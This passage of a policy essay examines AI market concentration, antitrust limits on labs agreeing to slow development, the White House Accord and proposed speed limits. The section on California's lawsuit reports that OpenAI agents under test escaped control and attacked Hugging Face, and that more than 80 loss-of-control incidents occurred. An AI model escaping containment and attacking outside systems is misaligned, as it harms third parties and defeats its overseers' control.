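The government was also using its leverage to remove a lab's restrictions, so more leverage makes AI safer only if the government wants it to be safer. When several labs compete for a contract, an agency can choose the one with the fewest limits, whether or not such limits protect the public. A monopolist could more easily insist on its limits, unless the government had legal powers to compel it to drop them.

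Countries without frontier labs are in a weaker position. The OECD warns that reliance on foreign AI exposes them to high prices, service interruptions and other governments' export controls. Suppose a lab earns $200 million a year in a small country where a new safety rule would cost it $300 million. The lab would do better to leave. The government could risk that if customers could switch to a rival that already met the rule, but if the lab were a monopolist, they would have nothing comparable to switch to.

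### California sues OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, tests whether a state can enforce safety after something has gone wrong. About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days in July. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. It also says that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The court has not yet ruled on these accusations.

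Having one company to pursue helped the state move quickly. It served a subpoena on September 30 and sued less than seven weeks later. Fifteen states also demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and Alabama opened its own investigation of the company. A separate lawsuit by four nonprofits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), covers most of the American AI frontier with only five defendants: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

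But the state had trouble getting information. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. California accuses the company of answering its subpoenas mainly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If there were only one lab, a court could not test that defence by comparing the lab with others.

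California brought its case under its public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which both apply to every kind of business. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI organisations in the case, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead found that each organisation had misled a million customers and counted each customer as a violation, the penalty would be $5 billion.

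The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and wants a court to order changes to how the company works. Such an order could matter more than the fines. Many businesses depend on OpenAI's models, so a judge might hesitate to shut down its services. An order to isolate dangerous tests would be much easier to impose, because existing customers could keep using the models.

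The case may still come too late to affect the models that caused the harm, because labs replace their models every few months and lawsuits can last for years. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, three months before California sued. The threat of enforcement may have contributed to that decision.

### Models beyond the government's reach

A few companies can make most of the sales in a market even when many other developers have capable models. A rule that covered only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would apply to nearly all business API spending, but it would miss the open-weight models that process about half of the tokens on OpenRouter.

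Open-weight models are hard to regulate after release. A government can punish the developer or stop companies from offering the model commercially, but it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Users can also retrain their copies to remove the safeguards. The best time to regulate such a model is before its release, which is difficult if the developer is abroad.

Foreign labs also strengthen domestic labs' arguments against regulation, because a domestic lab can say that strict rules will only send customers to China. How convincing this is depends on the rule and on how far behind the foreign models are. Customers might leave over a six-month testing requirement, but probably not over a requirement to report accidents. SB 53 limits one version of the argument. It lets a lab disregard the risk from information its model gives out if people could get much the same information elsewhere,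 but not if the only other sources are AI models.

### Chips and cloud computing

Even if there were hundreds of labs, most of them might need the same few suppliers. The OECD's 2023 market shares imply an HHI of at least 8,100 for GPUs, where Nvidia dominates, and at least 1,825 for cloud computing. A government can therefore have considerable leverage over AI through these suppliers.

If 50 labs rented all their computing power from three cloud companies, the government could require those three to identify any customer planning a very large training run, and then inspect only those customers. The American chip rule of November 2026 already works in a similar way, since the United States can't easily inspect Chinese labs but can control the chips they rent abroad.

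These controls work best for large training runs. They do little about a small model that someone has already downloaded, and they can't easily affect chips that a lab already owns. Better training methods could also let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

Using cloud companies as inspectors also creates a conflict of interest, because they own parts of some labs and compete with others. A cloud company that had to examine its customers' training plans could learn a rival's secrets or delay the rival's work. The government could reduce this danger by having cloud companies report only how much computing each customer uses and leaving closer inspection to government staff.

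Some governments also have more of this leverage than others. The United States can use Nvidia and the big American cloud companies to influence labs around the world, but most countries can't do the same, however concentrated those markets become.

### When do fewer labs help?

Fewer labs are easier to regulate if the government can inspect them without relying on their own accounts, can manage without any one of them for a while, and has authority over the developers of the most dangerous models. California's difficulty in getting information from OpenAI suggests that the United States is far from being able to inspect labs independently. It comes closest to being able to manage without one of them, since the Pentagon could choose another supplier. It has authority over only some of the relevant developers, because the leading labs are American but capable Chinese models are widely available.

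If these conditions aren't met, concentration mainly helps the companies. They can control what officials know, threaten to withdraw services, or point to competitors that the rules don't cover. Governments can offset some of this advantage by controlling chips and cloud computing, but this mainly works for those with authority over the suppliers.

The effect of losing one lab also depends on how many remain. An inspection team saves eleven weeks whether the number of labs falls from ten to nine or from two to one. Nine labs still leave plenty of rivals for comparison, but when only one remains, the government has no other lab to compare it with and no alternative supplier.

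## Can policy limit both market power and racing?

Competition law tries to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, but some proposals for making AI safer depend on such agreements. Suppose three labs each spend $20 billion a year on training and agree to train half as often. Each would save $10 billion a year, and customers would wait longer for better models. The agreement might prevent a disaster if safety researchers used the extra time well, but otherwise it would be an ordinary cartel. A competition authority would find it hard to tell in advance which outcome to expect.

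### What rivals may agree to

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds automatically, such as price fixing and most agreements to limit output. They judge the rest by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The EU's equivalent, Article 101 of its main treaty, mentions agreements that limit "technical development". An agreement can be exempt from Article 101 if it brings real improvements, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves some competition.

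| Agreement between labs | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety findings | Usually lawful if the labs leave out prices, release dates and product plans | Much the same |
| Adopt common tests | Usually lawful if the tests don't unfairly exclude rivals | Usually lawful if the process is open and the tests are voluntary |
| Delay or limit development | Probably illegal unless a law requires or permits it | Probably illegal unless it meets all four conditions |

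Sharing safety findings carries the least antitrust risk. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could generally share information about cyberattacks, because it is technical and very different from information about prices or business plans. A report on how an AI agent escaped from a test should be similar.

Common tests are riskier because the firms that write a test can use it against a competitor. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law still applied to them. Leading labs could similarly exclude competitors by agreeing on a test that requires their own kind of monitoring system.

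Agreements to limit development are the hardest to defend under antitrust law. American engineers once argued that their professional society should be allowed to ban competitive bidding because it would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this in 1978 because a defendant can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The main safety argument for slowing AI down is also that competition is harmful.

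In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. It did not object to the same companies standardising a tank opening. Labs would have a better case under the four conditions, because they would be trying to make their products safer, while the carmakers' agreement made theirs dirtier. But labs would have to judge for themselves whether they met the conditions. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and its only informal safe harbour for competitors' standards covers sustainability.

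Companies that obey a law aren't making an agreement with one another, and American law also lets rivals lobby together for new laws. Labs can therefore lobby for a common limit with fairly little legal risk, provided they don't agree to follow it before it becomes law.

### The waiver request and the lawsuit

In mid-September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed slowing AI development in three steps. Labs would first let outside evaluators work inside them. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Governments would have to permit these conversations but not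 take part in them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that labs should pace the frontier and promised to give evaluators similar access. He soon added that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law. A day later, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) gives this sequence of events.

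Both companies could be right, because they may have meant different kinds of cooperation. Labs probably need a waiver to agree on how fast to train, but probably not to tell one another about a containment failure.

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they seek an injunction and triple damages. If 10 million subscribers had each lost $2 a month for six months, for example, the damages would be $120 million, tripled to $360 million.

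The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. Stan points out that the complaint doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

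Public agreement that AI should slow down, such as Musk's post that "Dario is right," is weak evidence of a contract to slow it down. Lehane's statement is stronger evidence of cooperation, but it doesn't show that the labs agreed on a speed. The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something, which will be difficult because labs have kept releasing better models. But even a weak case can discourage useful talks, and companies have a reason not to request permission if the request is treated as evidence of guilt.

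It appears that the court has not yet ruled and the US government has not granted a waiver. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" and argue that labs can structure safety talks without an exemption. Published guidance from the antitrust agencies could settle most questions about sharing findings and using common tests. But that guidance would be a weak defence for an agreement on the pace of AI development, because private plaintiffs could still sue.

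### The White House Accord

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord commits them to controls on their models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. It is voluntary but "morally binding", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

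The Accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI. Gan therefore expects labs to race as fast as before, since each would still gain as much by speeding up, though the audits could reduce risk by improving safety work. The Accord also creates little antitrust risk because it doesn't limit speed. The president's approval would not have protected a pact to slow down, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that officials' approval can't excuse an illegal agreement unless Congress has authorised it.

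The Accord was still voluntary in early December. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But when the administration announced the Accord, the vice president said he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

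### How the policies compare

Governments can target the number of labs, their profits, or their speed directly. A policy that reduces market power can speed up the race, and one that slows the race can increase market power.

| Policy | Likely effect on market power | Likely effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate mergers | Increases it | Slows the race, unless the merged lab uses its extra computing to go faster |
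| Block mergers | Keeps it from growing | Leaves the race as it is |
| Regulate labs like utilities | Reduces it | Depends on which profits the rules limit |
| Require access and interoperability | Reduces it | Could go either way |
| Set a common safety rule | Increases it if small labs can't afford to comply | Slows the race if the rule limits speed |
| Impose liability | Increases it if only large labs can get insurance | Slows the race if labs expect to pay |
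| Create a public developer | Reduces it | Speeds up the race if the public lab joins it |

### Mergers

Based on 2026 figures for business API spending, a merger of OpenAI and Google would add 558 points to the HHI, more than five times the increase at which American regulators presume a merger illegal. The safety case for allowing such a merger is that two labs have less reason to race than three. However, the two remaining labs would have made no commitment about their speed, and a merger is very hard to undo. A government could make its approval conditional on the merged lab accepting a limit on development. But a government with the power to enforce such a limit could probably impose it on separate labs too, which would preserve competition.

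Blocking mergers preserves alternatives for customers and regulators. It can also keep a struggling lab in the race, and evidence from banks suggests that firms with little to lose take more risks. American law partly deals with this by allowing a failing company to sell itself to a competitor if it has no other realistic way to survive.

### Regulating labs like utilities

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* recommends a two-part strategy. First, regulators should keep the market contestable by stopping leading labs from shutting out newcomers, for example through predatory pricing, and by watching their ties to suppliers and customers. Second, if one or a few labs dominate anyway, regulators may need to treat them like public utilities, requiring reasonable prices, equal access and minimum standards for quality, including safety. Vipra and Korinek also want AI services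 to follow the same rules as services provided by people, so that a lender, for example, could not escape discrimination law by using a model to make its decisions.

The two parts can conflict, because keeping the market open to newcomers may add labs to the race. The safety standards in the second part would then matter more.

Goldstein and Salib object that price regulation would discourage innovation. They argue that some market power works like a patent, because the hope of high profits encourages companies to invest in research. They therefore recommend doing nothing for now, even if labs have some market power. They were responding to the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who had warned that a government that waits will face a stronger monopolist later. For anyone who thinks research is already going too fast, discouraging it would be a benefit of price regulation.

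Whether price regulation would slow the race depends on which profits it reduces. In Gan's model, labs compete for a prize worth three times each lab's other business, and they accept a month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. If regulation halved only the prize, this threshold would fall to about 5.8 points, nearly as low as the 5.0 for two racing labs. If it halved all of the labs' profits equally, the threshold wouldn't change, because the prize would still be worth three times each lab's other business.

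Traditional utility regulation could speed up development. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that a utility has reason to overinvest when regulators base its profits on its capital. If a lab could earn 10 percent on its data centres while investors required only 8 percent, each extra $1 billion would bring it $20 million a year above what investors required. A regulator could avoid this by capping prices instead of returns, but it would have to keep revising the caps as models changed.

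### Access and interoperability

An access duty requires a lab or distributor to serve others on fair terms, and interoperability makes it easier for customers to move work between models. If customers can switch easily, a dominant lab has less power to raise prices. Judge Mehta's restrictions on Google's Gemini contracts have a similar purpose.

Easy switching can also make a small lead more valuable. Suppose a lab's lead would last three months. The lab has much more reason to hurry if 60 percent of its rivals' customers can switch in that time than if only 10 percent can. But those customers can leave just as easily when a rival catches up, so the lead is worth less in the long run. Which effect is larger depends on how long labs expect a lead to last.

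Equal-access rules also need exceptions. A lab that had to serve everyone on the same terms might be unable to restrict a dangerous hacking tool to a few trusted security firms. Regulators could let labs refuse customers for published safety reasons, though a lab might then use safety as an excuse to refuse its competitors.

### Liability and a public lab

Liability slows a lab down by making it take into account the harm it could do to others, but only up to what the lab is worth. Compulsory insurance would help, but it would favour large labs. A premium of $300 million a year would be 0.4 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue and 30 percent of the revenue of a lab earning $1 billion. Premiums based on the danger each lab poses would be fairer to a small, careful lab, if insurers could measure that danger.

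A public developer, meaning a lab the government owned or funded, could offer an alternative when private labs raised prices. Its staff could also advise regulators without worrying about future jobs in the industry. The danger is that it would join the race, with public money behind it and a government tempted to use it for military advantage.

A public lab could, however, deliberately stay six months behind the frontier. Goldstein and Salib argue that a model as good as the current best can be trained cheaply six months later. The lab could therefore hold down prices, much as open-weight models do, without pushing the frontier forward. The government would have to resist the temptation to catch up.

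### Would safety rules protect the leaders?

A safety rule that the government sets for all labs avoids the antitrust problem, but critics say it would help the largest ones. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that the warnings of Anthropic's Dario Amodei "conveniently" crush his competition. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, says Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

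Compliance costs small firms proportionally more. In the Cournot model, a market with $100 billion of sales and a fixed cost of $4 billion per lab supports five labs. Compliance would have to add $2.25 billion a year to each lab's costs before the number fell to four. A $50 million audit would therefore make almost no difference to the number of frontier labs, but it would more than double the costs of a developer that spends $40 million a year.

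An exemption for small developers deals with much of this. A post on X from Anthropic's side, archived by the newsletter The Code, argues that California's SB 53 exempts companies below a revenue threshold and that Anthropic wants stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones. On this view, the rules give challengers an advantage. But an exempt developer may be only months behind, so it could soon have a model as dangerous as those the rule was written for. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover that developer, but it would also bring back some of the compliance cost.

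### Slowing three labs without removing one

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would make labs wait before using a new frontier model to build the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law. Anthropic is also delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

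The difference between 14 and 90 days makes commercial sense. With the numbers in Gan's model, a lab's chance of winning would drop from 50 to about 44.5 percent if it fell 90 days behind one equal rival. If both labs had to wait, each would still have a 50 percent chance. A 90-day wait would set a lab back by less than 90 days, because it could keep using its older models for research in the meantime.

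In theory, a common rule can therefore slow a race without reducing the number of firms. If each of three labs could spend only 10 percent of its computing power on capability research, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's model would be 52 percent, about the same as with two racing labs and no rule. Customers would still have three suppliers. A mild limit would achieve little, because the labs' computing power keeps growing. Cutting the research share from 50 to 25 percent would lengthen the takeoff period only from 18 to 22 months.

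A speed limit might even reduce market power. Suppose two labs each improve their models by 50 percent a year, and the follower also copies 30 percent of the gap between them. A gap of 20 points grows to 24 after a year. If a rule halves the rate of improvement to 25 percent and copying continues at the same rate, the gap shrinks to 19. Less frequent training would also lower each lab's fixed costs, so the market could support more labs. But if the rule also made copying harder, for example by keeping new models secret for longer, it could protect the leader.

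All of this depends on enforcement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that the company proposing the slowdown is currently winning the race. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. But Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up.

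The penalties would have to be very large. A lab that secretly skipped a 90-day wait while its only rival obeyed would raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 55.5 percent. If the prize were worth $100 billion, cheating would earn the lab about $5.5 billion on average. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the fine would have to exceed $11 billion to deter it. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million. A government could instead stop the lab from selling the model, which is easier when customers have other suppliers.

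An American law would also not apply to Chinese labs. If it delayed American labs by six months, they could lose most of their lead. Amodei proposes seeking an agreement with China while keeping the export controls on chips. The controls could preserve the lead for longer, but they also give China a reason to doubt that the United States wants to slow down for safety.
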